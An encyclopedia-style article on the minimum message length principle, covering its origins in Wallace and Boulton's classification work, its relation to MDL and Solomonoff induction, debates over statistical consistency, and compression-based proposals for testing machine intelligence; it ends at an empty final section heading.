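# Minimum message length: Wallace and Boulton's principle, universal induction and the measurement of intelligence

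## 1968: The best classification is the shortest description of the data

Minimum message length (MML) is a Bayesian principle of statistical inference. It defines the best hypothesis for a body of data as the one that allows the shortest message stating first the hypothesis and then the data, encoded using that hypothesis. A more complicated hypothesis takes longer to state, so it is preferred only if it shortens the encoded data by more than its own extra length. Chris Wallace, a physicist who had moved into computing, and his student David Boulton published the idea in 1968, based on work at the University of Sydney. They intended it only for sorting things into classes.

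Ray Solomonoff had published a closely related theory of prediction in 1964, but Wallace and Boulton did not know of it. Jorma Rissanen began developing the similar method of minimum description length (MDL) in 1978. From the late 1990s David Dowe, Wallace's colleague at Monash University in Melbourne, applied the link between compression and inference to measuring intelligence, first with the philosopher Alan Hájek and then with the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo.

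Wallace and Boulton approached the principle from opposite directions. Wallace (2003), in *A Brief History of MML*, traced his interest to a seminar he heard as a physics student. A group had found that the intensity of certain cosmic rays rose and fell with the Earth's orientation to the stars, at the 1% level of significance. Wallace noticed that the fit held only if the peak lay within a window of about two hours, and that the group would have been just as excited by a peak in any of the day's twelve such windows. The chance of a false alarm was therefore about one in eight, or closer to one in five after allowing for other patterns they would have welcomed, such as two peaks a day or one a year. Over the next year the effect disappeared. Wallace concluded that the more precisely one has to specify a hypothesis to make it fit, the less a good fit counts in its favour.

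Boulton was an electrical engineer whose master's project on fast switching circuits had reached a dead end. He thought of a theory as a concise description of data, and his favourite example was the periodic table. When he and Wallace turned to classification, Boulton wanted to compress the data and Wallace wanted a proper Bayesian analysis. They argued for weeks, did the mathematics separately, and found that they had reached the same result.

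### Why a probability is also a length

The two approaches agree because of a result that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1948. Suppose a sender has to report which of several events has happened, using strings of 0s and 1s that a receiver can cut apart without commas. No string may then be the beginning of another, and this makes short strings scarce. A sender who spends the string 0 on one event gives up every other string that starts with 0, which is half the supply. A string of L digits uses up a share 2^(−L). The average message is shortest when each event's share of the supply equals its probability p, so that

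L = −log₂ p bits.

Four events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 can be encoded as 0, 10, 110 and 111, which are exactly the ideal lengths. The average report then takes 1.75 binary digits, compared with 2 for a code that gives all four events strings of the same length. Ideal lengths are rarely whole numbers, but in a long message rounding adds almost nothing to the total. With natural logarithms, the unit of length is the nit, about 1.44 bits.

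Now let the message have two parts. The first names a hypothesis H and the second states the data D in the code that would be most efficient if H were true. The total length is

−log Pr(H) − log Pr(D|H).

Bayes's theorem gives the posterior probability of a hypothesis H given data D as Pr(H) × Pr(D|H) / Pr(D), and Pr(D) is the same for every hypothesis. The hypothesis with the highest posterior probability therefore has the shortest two-part message, as Wallace and Dowe (2000) explain in *MML clustering of multi-state, Poisson, von Mises circular and Gaussian distributions*.

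For example, suppose one coin in 1,024 has two heads and the rest are fair. Asserting "two-headed" takes 10 bits, and asserting "fair" takes practically none. Each head then adds 1 bit to the "fair" message and nothing to the "two-headed" one. After ten heads in a row, the two messages are about the same length. After thirteen, the "two-headed" message is 3 bits shorter, and the odds in its favour are 2³, or 8 to 1. The comparison needs only the lengths, so nobody has to send the messages or even write them out.

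Wallace, in *How to do Inductive Inference using Information Theory*, a talk from 1993, called such a two-part message an "explanation", and accepted it only if it was shorter than the plain record of the data. He also noted that this goes beyond ordinary Bayesian practice in how it handles real numbers, such as the mass of the electron, which many hypotheses contain. A single value on a continuum has a probability density but no probability above zero, and the logarithm of a density is not a message length. A finite message can only state the number to limited precision. Most of the mathematics of 1968 dealt with how much precision is worth the added length.

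### Classification as a message in five parts

In the 1960s, biologists and others who classified things by computer usually started with a measure of similarity between individuals and looked for groups whose members were alike. The many measures available produced significantly different classifications of the same things. In *An information measure for classification*, Wallace and Boulton (1968) complained that users were left to pick whichever result they found most useful. They cited a 1967 study of a plant genus in which the coefficient whose results best matched accepted taxonomy had no obvious statistical basis. They wanted a way to score a classification that didn't depend on how it was produced.

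Their score drops similarity between individuals. It compares an individual with a class, through the probability that a member of that class would have the individual's measurements. If a class is a good one, its name already conveys most of what there is to know about a member, and only small deviations remain to record. The full message for a collection of things, each with the same list of attributes, has five parts:

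1. the number of classes;
2. a dictionary of class names, with shorter names for commoner classes;
3. a description of how each attribute is distributed within each class;
4. the class name of each thing;
5. each thing's attribute values, in the code for its class.

Parts 1 to 3 state the hypothesis about the population, and parts 4 and 5 use it to describe the things. (Later accounts include part 4 in the hypothesis, which leaves the total length unchanged.) The receiver already knows how many things and attributes there are, what kind each attribute is, and the range and accuracy of the measurements. Wallace and Boulton treated any number of classes from 1 to about 100 as equally likely, so part 1 has a constant length and they ignored it. They assumed that within each class, continuous measurements follow a normal distribution and different attributes are uncorrelated.

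An information statistic by Lance and Williams came fairly close to Wallace and Boulton's measure. It compared the code length of two groups combined with their code length when separate, but left out the length needed to state which group each thing belongs to and to describe the codes. Counting that extra length keeps the number of classes from growing too large.

### How precisely to state a mean

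To describe a class, the sender has to state its mean. Rounding the mean coarsely makes it shorter to state but lengthens the code for the class's members, because the rounded value is off-centre. Beyond a certain precision, extra digits add more to the message than they save in encoding the members.

Let the class have n members with standard deviation σ, let the possible means span a range a, and let the sender quote the mean to the nearest multiple of a spacing b. There are a/b values to choose from, so the statement costs ln(a/b) nits. Rounding shifts the quoted mean from the true sample mean by some error f between −b/2 and +b/2. If all errors in that interval are equally likely, the average of f² is b²/12. Under a normal distribution a shift of f adds f²/(2σ²) nits per member on average, so the n members together pay an expected n·b²/(24σ²). The part of the total that depends on b is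 therefore

−ln b + n·b²/(24σ²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives −1/b + n·b/(12σ²) = 0, or

b = σ√(12/n).

With n = 48 the best spacing is half a standard deviation. If the range is 8σ there are 16 possible statements, and the mean costs ln 16 nits, which is 4 bits. Other spacings do worse:

| Spacing | Cost of stating the mean (nits) | Expected cost of rounding (nits) | Total (nits) |
|---|---|---|---|
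| σ | 2.08 | 2.00 | 4.08 |
| σ/2 | 2.77 | 0.50 | 3.27 |
| σ/4 | 3.47 | 0.13 | 3.59 |

At the optimal spacing, rounding adds half a nit to the message, whatever n is. The typical rounding error then equals σ/√n, the standard error, which is the amount by which a sample mean typically misses the population mean. So the sender states the mean about as precisely as the data determine it. Quadrupling the data halves the spacing, which adds one bit to the statement of the mean.

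By the same reasoning, the best value to quote for the standard deviation uses n − 1 as the divisor. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the data most probable, uses n. Wallace and Boulton noted that using n − 1 gives a less biased estimate.

The length of the message needed to state a hypothesis acts as minus the logarithm of its prior probability, so Wallace and Boulton also expected critics to object that nobody can know the form of a prior. They replied that the prior probability of a parameter lying near x is f(x) dx, a density times a width, and argued that the important part is the width dx, not the shape of f. Their own f was flat over a range taken from the observed spread of the whole collection.

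This is a good defence of the estimates, because in the example above, doubling the range to 16σ doesn't change the best spacing and adds only ln 2, or 0.69 nits, to the message. It is a weaker defence of the number of classes, because with thirty measurements the same doubling adds about 21 nits to the description of every class. That could change which classification is chosen when two are close in length.

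### How many classes

Adding a class never makes a classification fit the data worse. At worst the extra class is empty, and usually it can closely fit a few similar things. Wallace and Boulton pointed out that the part of the message describing the individual things gets steadily shorter as the number of classes grows, so maximum likelihood cannot choose that number. Other programs of the time used an arbitrary rule or level of similarity to decide when to stop.

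Each added class also lengthens the message, because the class itself must be described. By Wallace and Boulton's formulas, describing one class of 30 things on 30 continuous measurements takes at least 79 nits before any member is encoded. The number of classes to infer is the one that minimizes the total length, somewhere between one class for everything and one class per thing.

A small case worked from their equations, with 100 measurements of a single quantity in two equal clumps, shows how cautious this makes the method. One class needs no labels. With two, each label takes ln 2 nits, or 69.3 for all 100, and the dictionary brings this to 71.6. Stating a second mean and standard deviation adds about 6 more. But the description of each measurement gets shorter by ln r, where r is the spread of the whole sample divided by the spread within a class. The second class shortens the whole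 description only if 100 ln r exceeds about 77.6, so r has to be at least 2.17. The variance of the whole sample is the variance within a class plus the square of half the distance between the centres, so the centres must be a little over 3.8 within-class standard deviations apart. By comparison, a mixture of two equal bell curves already has two peaks once the centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart.

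The break-even distance falls a great deal with more attributes, because a thing needs only one label however many measurements it has. With thirty independent measurements, all equally separated, the same formulas give a distance of about 0.7 standard deviations on each.

### The seal skulls

Wallace and Boulton wrote a program, Snob, for the university's KDF 9 computer to search for the classification with the shortest message. Dowe explains in *Snob page* that the name comes from Wallace's joke that the program makes "arbitrary class distinctions". By 1968 they had run it on only one data set that already had an established classification. It consisted of about 30 measurements on each of 217 fur seal skulls, which Judith King of the British Museum had supplied. By the paper's count, the skulls came from six species, all of the genus *Arctocephalus*.

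| Species | Skulls | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A. tropicalis gazella* | 78 | 60 | 18 |
| *A. doriferus* | 44 | 34 | 10 |
| *A. australis* | 34 | 31 | 3 |
| *A. tropicalis tropicalis* | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| *A. pusillus* | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| *A. forsteri* | 18 | 16 | 2 |

The program had neither the sex of the skulls nor the place of capture. It found seven classes, and the published comparison with zoology accounts for 213 of the skulls:

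| Class | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 *doriferus*, 9 *pusillus* | none |
| 2 | none | 17 *gazella*, 1 *tropicalis* |
| 3 | 23 *australis*, 6 *doriferus*, 4 *pusillus*, 3 *forsteri* | none |
| 4 | 12 *forsteri*, 7 *tropicalis*, 7 *australis* | none |
| 5 | none | 10 *doriferus*, 5 *pusillus*, 2 *australis*, 1 *gazella*, 1 *forsteri* |
| 6 | 59 *gazella*, 1 *tropicalis*, 1 *australis* | none |
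| 7 | 7 *tropicalis* | 8 *tropicalis*, 1 *forsteri* |

Six of the seven classes contain only one sex, even though the program had no record of sex. The clearest success is *gazella*, with 59 of its 60 males in one class and 17 of its 18 females in another.

Wallace and Boulton discussed three main mismatches. The program could not separate *pusillus* from *doriferus* and divided them only by sex. Within each sex, the average measurements of the two seldom differ by more than about 0.3 standard deviations, well under the break-even distance worked out above. Wallace and Boulton also found the skulls hard to tell apart by eye. According to Wallace, writing in 2003, zoologists had come to count the two as separate populations of one species, which seems closer to the program's result.

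The second mismatch concerns age. The classification put seven of the fifteen *tropicalis* males with the females, and these were the younger males, which look more like females. The *pusillus*, *doriferus* and *forsteri* skulls in class 3 also came from young males. The assumption of uncorrelated attributes may have made this worse, because a young skull is presumably small in many dimensions at once and the formulas count each dimension as separate evidence.

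The males of *tropicalis* and *forsteri* shared a class. Wallace and Boulton attributed this to small samples and to a real similarity between the two groups, whose averages seldom differed by more than about 0.5 standard deviations.

These results are good evidence that minimizing message length can recover real biological groups without specifying the number of groups in advance. Wallace and Boulton had not yet scored any classification produced by another numerical method, so the results are no evidence that their method is better than the others.

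### Assigning things to classes in part

The 1968 message had a flaw that was hard to see with the seals and their thirty measurements. In the example of the two clumps, a second class added 77.6 nits that had to be saved elsewhere, and 69.3 of them were used to state which clump each measurement belonged to. That part of the message grows in proportion to the sample, so more data does not reduce the nits needed per measurement. Wallace and Boulton had written that a larger sample makes weakly separated classes more likely to be distinguished, but by their own formulas, two equal classes with one measurement per item must be more than 2√3, or about 3.5, within-class standard deviations apart for a second class to shorten the message, even with unlimited data.

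Wallace and Dowe, in *Intrinsic classification by MML*, conceded the point and put the limit at 2.5 true standard deviations. Below that distance the shortest message wrongly describes a single class, however large the sample. (Part of the gap between the two figures comes from the yardstick. Cutting two overlapping classes apart trims their tails, so each looks narrower than it is.)

Definite assignment also distorts the classes it does find. For example, two classes might be bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and centres 2 apart. If every thing is assigned to the class with the nearer centre, the centres appear to be 2.33 apart and the standard deviations appear to be 0.80.

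The remedy was to assign each thing partially to several classes. Let p(j, x) be the probability that a thing belongs to class j and has measurements x. Naming the best class and then encoding x takes a message of length −log of the largest p(j, x). The probability of seeing x is the sum of p(j, x) over all the classes, so a code of length −log of that sum should exist, and it is never longer than the message that names a single class.

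Wallace and Dowe illustrated the saving with a thing exactly halfway between two equally common classes. Either label works equally well, so the sender can use the choice to carry information. The sender looks at the next binary digit of the message, names the first class if it is 0 and the second if it is 1, and leaves that digit out. After decoding the thing and seeing that it lies halfway, the receiver can recover the missing digit from the label. This makes the message one bit shorter without losing information. For a thing nearer one class than the other, the sender uses the same method to pick each class in proportion to p(j, x), and the saving is smaller.

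If two proposed classes coincide completely, each thing saves a full bit. In the example, that saves 100 bits, or 69.3 nits, which is exactly the length the labels had added. A second class then has to save only enough to offset its own description, which takes a few nits, so two overlapping classes can be detected if the sample is large enough. The program gets the same expected length without performing the trick, by dividing each thing among the classes in those same proportions. Jorgensen and McLachlan (2008), in *Wallace's approach to unsupervised learning*, date the change to the revision of Snob in the 1980s.

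Message length ranks candidate classifications but doesn't generate them, so Snob has to search for them. It starts from a working set of classes and alternately re-estimates their parameters and memberships. It also tries splitting one class or merging two, and keeps the change if it shortens the message. The search can get stuck at a classification that no small change improves, so users restart it from random classes and keep the result with the shortest message.

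Later versions of the program added distributions for counts and for angles, and Wallace and Dowe report that it found clusters among several thousand sets of angles from protein molecules. For word counts from seventeenth-century texts, they preferred the normal distribution to the Poisson, the textbook choice for counts, because the normal gave a shorter message.

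## From 1975: A general method of inference, compared with MDL and Solomonoff induction

Boulton followed Wallace to Monash in 1968 and wrote a doctoral thesis on classes nested inside larger classes. Wallace recalled that, towards the end of that work, he realised the method could apply beyond classification, because a hypothesis could be any general statement about the source of some data. In 1975 the two published a general version, strict MML, which defines the best possible set of two-part messages for any problem with a prior and a well-defined family of hypotheses.

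### A code book fixed in advance

The sender and receiver have to agree on a code before either sees the data. Otherwise the sender could give the shortest code word to whichever hypothesis happened to fit. In strict MML they agree on a code book, which *False Oracles and SMML Estimators* (Wallace, 1996) builds as follows.

Let h(θ) be the prior density of an unknown quantity θ, and f(x|θ) the probability of data x if θ is the true value. Averaging f(x|θ) over the prior gives r(x), the probability of x before anyone knows θ. Now divide all the possible data sets into groups and attach one estimate θᵢ to each group. A sender whose data fall in group i asserts θᵢ. The probability qᵢ of having to make that assertion is the sum of r(x) over the group, so the whole message has length

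−log qᵢ − log f(x|θᵢ).

The strict MML code book uses the groups and estimates that make this length shortest on average. Larger groups shorten the assertion but lengthen the second part, the same trade-off as in rounding a mean.

Ten tosses of a coin are few enough to solve completely. Let θ be the probability of heads and let the prior be uniform. Every number of heads from 0 to 10 then has probability 1/11. The best groups are runs of neighbouring counts, which leaves 1,024 ways to cut up the eleven counts, and the shortest average message comes from this book:

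| Number of heads | Estimate of θ | Length of the assertion (nits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.40 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 6 to 9 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.40 |

Its mirror image, with groups 1 to 4 and 5 to 9, does equally well. Ten tosses thus justify only four distinguishable statements about the coin. The message averages 5.98 nits, compared with 5.85 for a one-part code built directly on r(x), so naming a hypothesis adds 0.13 nits.

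Few other problems are so easy. In *Asymptotic theory and first-order bias of the Wallace-Freeman estimator*, Makalic and Schmidt (2026) describe the search for the best grouping as intractable except in special low-dimensional cases. Wallace found the mathematics of strict MML "almost unusable" and looked for approximations.

### The Wallace–Freeman formula

The approximation that became standard owes something to Irish stone circles. An engineer, Alexander Thom, had argued that the builders of megalithic circles laid them out as exact geometric figures based on Pythagorean triangles. John Patrick brought Wallace his survey data and tested the claim by message length, finding some evidence for at least one of Thom's shapes and none for the others. The result attracted Peter Freeman, a professor of statistics at Leicester who had analysed Thom's data himself. He came to Monash for a sabbatical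 year, and in 1987 he and Wallace published a formula that needs no code book. (A statistical journal had earlier turned down one of Wallace's papers because a referee found it objectionable that anyone could improve maximum likelihood by adding obscure terms.)

For a single unknown quantity the length of the message, in nits, is approximately

−ln h(θ) + ½ ln F(θ) − ln f(x|θ) + ½ − ½ ln 12.

F(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the data become improbable as θ moves away from its true value. For the mean of n measurements with standard deviation σ, it equals n/σ². The best spacing found in 1968, σ√(12/n), is therefore √(12/F), and the formula applies that spacing to any smooth problem. The prior probability of the interval around a quoted value is roughly the density h times the spacing. Minus the logarithm of that product gives the first two terms and the −½ ln 12.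 The third term is the length of the data, and the remaining ½ is the expected increase in message length from rounding.

With several unknowns, F becomes the determinant of a matrix, and the interval becomes a multidimensional cell whose shape affects the constant. Wallace noted that in two dimensions, hexagonal cells waste slightly less than square ones.

For a coin with r heads in n tosses, F = n/(θ(1 − θ)). Under a uniform prior, h = 1 and the first term vanishes. The part of the length that depends on θ is −(r + ½) ln θ − (n − r + ½) ln(1 − θ), which is smallest at

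θ = (r + ½)/(n + 1).

Seven heads in ten tosses give an estimate of 0.68, with a spacing of 0.51. Stating the estimate takes 0.67 nits, rounding it adds 0.50, and encoding the tosses takes 6.12, for a total of 7.29. A fair coin gives a shorter message, because there is no estimate to state and the tosses take 10 ln 2, or 6.93 nits. With seventy heads in a hundred, the spacing falls to 0.16 and the three parts are 1.84, 0.50 and 61.09 nits. The total of 63.4 is shorter than the fair coin's 69.3, which favours the biased coin by odds of about 360 to 1.

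These totals leave out the nits needed to name the model. If "fair" and "biased" are equally likely beforehand, each name takes ln 2 nits and the difference between the totals is unchanged. If only one coin in a thousand is biased, naming the biased model takes 6.9 nits, and even after seventy heads in a hundred tosses the fair model gives a message about one nit shorter.

The result for ten tosses is also too close to rely on. Seven heads take 7.18 nits to encode with the code book in the table above, but 6.90 with its equally good mirror image, which makes the biased coin's message slightly shorter than the fair coin's.

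The Fisher term also makes the estimate independent of the scale used for the parameter. Bayesians often pick the value with the highest posterior density, which does depend on the scale. For seven heads in ten tosses and a uniform prior on θ, that value is 0.70. If the same prior is expressed in terms of the logarithm of the odds, the peak corresponds to θ = 0.67. The Wallace–Freeman estimate is 0.68 on both scales, because a change of scale multiplies h and √F by the same factor.

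Hypotheses can be grammars or logical rules as well as numbers. B. R. Gaines had inferred grammars from example sentences by building finite-state machines, simple devices that accept some strings and reject others. He had no rule for when to stop, so the machines grew until they accepted only the given examples. Michael Georgeff and Wallace supplied a rule by counting the length of the machine's description. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) applies the same principle to learning logical rules from examples.

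### Rissanen's alternative

In an IBM technical bulletin, Wallace came across Jorma Rissanen's work on inferring a model of a plant, such as a chemical plant, from its inputs and outputs. The mathematics looked like his own, except that one crucial term had a minus sign where he expected a plus. He wrote to Rissanen to suggest he take another look and enclosed some of his own papers, though he accepted that Rissanen had reached the idea independently.

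Rissanen's 1978 paper on MDL also used a two-part code. According to Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, the theory then grew around a more general object, a single distribution that stands in for a whole model. (A model here means a family of hypotheses, such as "the coin has some fixed bias".) One way to get such a distribution is to average over a prior. The way Rissanen came to regard as the purest form of MDL is normalized maximum likelihood, which has no prior in it:

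p(x) = maxθ f(x|θ) / Σᵧ maxθ f(y|θ).

The numerator is the probability of the actual data under the θ that fits them best. The denominator sums the same quantity over every data set y that could have occurred. The logarithm of this sum measures the complexity of the model, because the sum grows with the variety of data the model can fit well. For ten tosses of a coin the sum is 4.66, which adds 1.54 nits to the message. For a hundred tosses it is about 13.2, which adds 2.58 nits.

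The methods can be compared on the two coins:

| Code | 7 heads in 10 (nits) | 70 heads in 100 (nits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 6.93 | 69.3 |
| Biased coin, Wallace–Freeman | 7.29 | 63.4 |
| Biased coin, average over a uniform prior | 7.19 | 63.3 |
| Biased coin, normalized maximum likelihood | 7.65 | 63.7 |

All three ways of coding the biased coin give the same answers, so in a simple problem the choice of method matters little. The last two rows support the conclusion that the coin is biased but do not estimate by how much, and the distribution behind them does not describe a coin with any particular bias. By contrast, an MML message always specifies one full hypothesis, here a coin that lands heads 68% or 70% of the time. MDL also has estimators, but its users choose the model separately.

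The other disagreement is about priors, which Wallace's method needs and Rissanen wanted to avoid. Grünwald and Roos concede that the pure form of normalized maximum likelihood often fails, because the sum in the denominator is infinite for almost every parametric model whose data have no upper or lower limit, including a bell curve with unknown mean. They fix this by multiplying f(x|θ) by a "luckiness function" of θ, which the user chooses. If that function is a probability density, the MDL estimate is the value of θ with the highest posterior density when the function is used as the prior. Even in the coin problem, normalized maximum likelihood becomes practically indistinguishable, as the data grow, from averaging over one particular prior (the Jeffreys prior, proportional to √F). A user of modern MDL therefore also chooses a weighting over parameter values. The remaining dispute is about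 what that weighting means. For a Bayesian it expresses belief, while in MDL it is part of a code designed to perform well in the worst case.

Both sides argued their positions in a 1999 issue of the *Computer Journal* devoted to Kolmogorov complexity. Dowe records in *MML, MDL, Minimum Encoding Length Inference* that Rissanen replied there to Wallace and Dowe, they replied to him, and both sides wrote rejoinders.

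### Messages as programs

Kolmogorov complexity removes the need to choose a family of hypotheses in advance. A universal machine U is a computer that can imitate any other machine M after first reading a string chosen for M. Many different inputs can make U print a given string x and then stop. The number of bits in the shortest one is K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x. No program can calculate K(x) for every x, because some inputs make U run forever and no general test can identify them.

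Solomonoff had used such machines for prediction. Feed U random bits, and the probability that it prints x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of s),

summed over the inputs s that produce x. For prediction, Solomonoff also counted inputs whose output starts with x and carries on. The continuations, weighted by the same rule, give probabilities for what comes next. An input one bit shorter has twice the weight, so the most concise encodings of the past dominate the forecast.

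*Minimum Message Length and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Wallace and Dowe, 1999) connected this to MML by treating the two-part message as input to a universal machine. *MML, Hybrid Bayesian Network Graphical Models, Statistical Consistency, Invariance and Uniqueness* (Dowe, 2010) describes the construction. The first part of the message programs the machine with the hypothesis, and the machine prints nothing while reading it. The machine then reads the second part and uses the hypothesis to print the data. The MML inference is the hypothesis in the shortest input of this form.

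A first part of L bits amounts to a prior probability of 2^(−L), so the prior depends on the machine. Mathematics alone doesn't settle which machine to use, since there are infinitely many universal ones. Switching from one to another changes K by no more than the length of the program that makes the second imitate the first. Theorists often drop that constant because it doesn't grow with the data. Dowe objects that the choice of machine is a Bayesian choice like any other, and he is right for any realistic amount of data. An imitation program of 100 bits can shift the odds between two hypotheses by up to 100 bits, a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, while the hundred coin tosses above favoured the biased coin by only 8.5 bits.

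Even once the machine is chosen, the shortest two-part message is a reliable guide only if the data look random relative to every hypothesis under consideration and the hypotheses look random relative to the prior. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails for a hundred tosses. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, the message takes 69.3 nits, the same as for any other sequence of that length, although a very short program could print it. If no hypothesis under consideration allows for alternation, the fair coin gives the shortest message despite the obvious pattern.

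### Explaining with one hypothesis, predicting with many

Solomonoff's method keeps every program that fits the data and averages their forecasts, whereas MML picks one hypothesis. For prediction, averaging has a much better guarantee. If the true hypothesis is among those considered and has prior weight w, Solomonoff's theorem limits the total expected squared error of the averaged forecasts, over an endless sequence, to ln(1/w). *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* gives an exponentially larger limit, of the order of 1/w, for a predictor that always follows the best two-part message. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, proved that forecasts from two-part codes converge to the truth, and that the larger bound is sharp even when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias.

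The source of the gap is easier to see with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, each of which predicts every future bit with certainty. Someone who follows one hypothesis until it fails may eliminate only that one with each mistake, and so can be wrong 1,023 times. A majority vote of the surviving hypotheses can be wrong at most ten times, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. These are worst cases, and following one hypothesis often leads to far fewer mistakes.

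Wallace and Dowe accepted that prediction and inference call for different methods. A mixture of all programs predicts well, but it isn't a theory anyone can state, so Dowe insists on the two-part form for inference. This distinction matters again in the later work on intelligence. The bounds mean that a good explanation predicts less accurately than the mixture, and the loss can be large when the true hypothesis is complicated and data are few.

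### Does MML find the truth in the end?

Statisticians call an estimate consistent if it converges to the true value as data accumulate. Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved in 1991 that estimates from two-part codes of this kind are consistent for a wide range of problems. For ordinary smooth models with a fixed number of unknowns, Makalic and Schmidt show that the Wallace–Freeman estimate is consistent and differs from the maximum likelihood estimate by an amount that shrinks like 1/n. *Information Geometry and Asymptotic Theory for SMML Estimators*, a companion paper by Makalic and Schmidt (2026), proves consistency for strict MML too, but only under the assumption that the best code book becomes finer at the right rate as data accumulate.

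Maximum likelihood is also consistent in such models, so these cases give no reason to prefer MML. Its advocates pointed instead to a problem named after Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott. There are N groups of m measurements. Each group has its own unknown mean, and all share one unknown variance σ². Collecting more data adds groups, each with another unknown mean, while m stays fixed. Maximum likelihood estimates σ² by the average squared distance of the measurements from their own group's average. As N grows, this estimate converges to (m − 1)/m of the true value, which is half the true variance when each group has two measurements.

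In 1997 Dowe and Wallace showed that the Wallace–Freeman estimate gets this right. The reason is visible in the formula. They took a prior proportional to 1/σ, with the means spread evenly and independently of σ. Leaving out terms without σ, the message length is

ln σ − (N + 1) ln σ + Nm ln σ + Nm·s²/(2σ²),

where the first term comes from the prior, the second from the Fisher information and the rest from the data. The minimum is at σ² = m·s²/(m − 1), which is the correct answer. The second term makes the difference: noisier measurements justify a coarser statement of all N means, and this saving pushes the estimate of σ up.

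Later claims were more general. Brand (2016), in *MML is not Consistent for Neyman-Scott*, quotes several papers that treat MML as consistent without specifying a prior or a problem. He then changes the prior to 1/σ^(N+1), which amounts to expecting the means to be spread out in proportion to σ. The first term above becomes (N + 1) ln σ and cancels the second. This leaves only the likelihood, so the estimate is s² again. The Jeffreys prior causes the same cancellation in any problem, so wherever maximum likelihood is inconsistent, the Wallace–Freeman estimate with that prior is inconsistent too.

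Brand proved a similar result for strict MML. Under his prior, shifting or rescaling an optimal code book gives another optimal one, so each data set has a continuum of strict MML estimates, including the maximum-likelihood estimate. He lists it as unknown whether strict MML is consistent under Wallace's prior.

Brand answers the objection that the prior is contrived by arguing that Wallace's own 1/σ prior produces the same failure if each group's mean is written as a multiple of σ. A better defence of MML is that both priors are improper, meaning they don't add up to 1, so neither belongs to a usable code. Brand's proof for strict MML depends on a symmetry that no proper prior can have, so it leaves open what happens with a proper one. But the 1997 result, which shows that MML can be consistent where maximum likelihood fails, also rests on an improper prior. Brand's counterexample shows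 that whether MML is consistent depends on the prior.

Dowe has also conjectured that only MML and closely related Bayesian methods can, in general, be both consistent and independent of the scale on which the unknowns are expressed. Brand's *RKL* (2017) presents an estimator that minimizes an expected distance between probability distributions, and it has both properties on the Neyman–Scott problem under any non-degenerate prior. Brand describes the estimator as unrelated to MML, but it is a Bayesian method, and a result on one problem cannot settle a conjecture about inference in general.

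## From 1997: Compression as a test of intelligence

In 1997 the best-known test of machine intelligence was still the imitation game that Alan Turing had proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and the computer does well if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts Turing's prediction that in about fifty years, an average judge questioning a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage would have no more than a 70% chance of the right answer after five minutes. Wallace's work suggested that if a good explanation is one that compresses the data, then compression might be evidence of understanding that conversation alone can't provide.

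### Two machines that pass without understanding

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to some length, for example an hour. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Block thought it would pass Turing's test with "the intelligence of a toaster". McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the test must have a time limit, because otherwise no finite table is enough. The judges must also not compare notes, since the machine can always give the same answers to the same questions.

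John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, uses a person instead of the table. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book, looks up the Chinese symbols that come in, and sends out the symbols the rules prescribe. People outside receive sensible answers, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

Dowe and Hájek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed adding a requirement to the test. According to Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, the candidate must pass the Turing Test and also "have a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain". Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, instead describe the proposal as adding problems of inductive inference to the conversation. For instance, a judge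 might give a few sentences in an invented language and ask for the plural of a new word. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report that Dowe and Hájek made the proposal because they wanted to dismiss Searle's objection completely and because they held that inductive ability is necessary for intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient.

The 1998 version of the paper called the extension "non-behavioural". The label suits the demand for a compressed representation, because two machines can give identical answers while storing their knowledge differently, and only inspecting their internals would distinguish them. It suits the induction problems less well, since the candidate answers those in the conversation like any other question. That is probably why Hernández-Orallo and Dowe called the label arguable.

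The two versions also differ in strength. Block's table covers every conversation that fits into the time limit, including those in which the judge invents a language, so induction problems can't rule it out and only the limit on size can.

### How large the table would be

Experiments in which people guess the next letter of a text put the information in English at no more than about 1.3 bits per character. At that rate, a question of 50 characters takes 65 bits, so there are roughly 2⁶⁵, or 4 × 10¹⁹, plausible questions of that length. The table needs an answer for every sequence of questions, and there are about 2³²⁵, or 10⁹⁸, sequences of five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an estimate by Frank Tipler that the human brain can hold as much as 10¹⁵ bits. A program of that size would be about 10⁸³ times smaller than the table, even if each stored answer took only one bit.

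McDermott allowed the judge up to 85 words per turn, which gives about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. The observable universe has a volume of about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, so the table would not fit even if each entry took up only one cubic Planck length. For fifty exchanges, his published count is about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries.

A real machine that survives a long and varied conversation must therefore already have compressed what it knows. Dowe and the philosopher Graham Oppy argue similarly in their encyclopedia entry that if the laws of physics rule out the table, passing the test can still be good evidence of intelligence in the actual world. They add that physics may permit other ways of merely simulating intelligence. Short tests are especially vulnerable to these. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges in a small competition. Such chatbots typically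 work from scripts that take up very little space, so a limit on size does not exclude them. The representation must therefore be required to cover the subject as well as be short.

### Could the table be intelligent after all?

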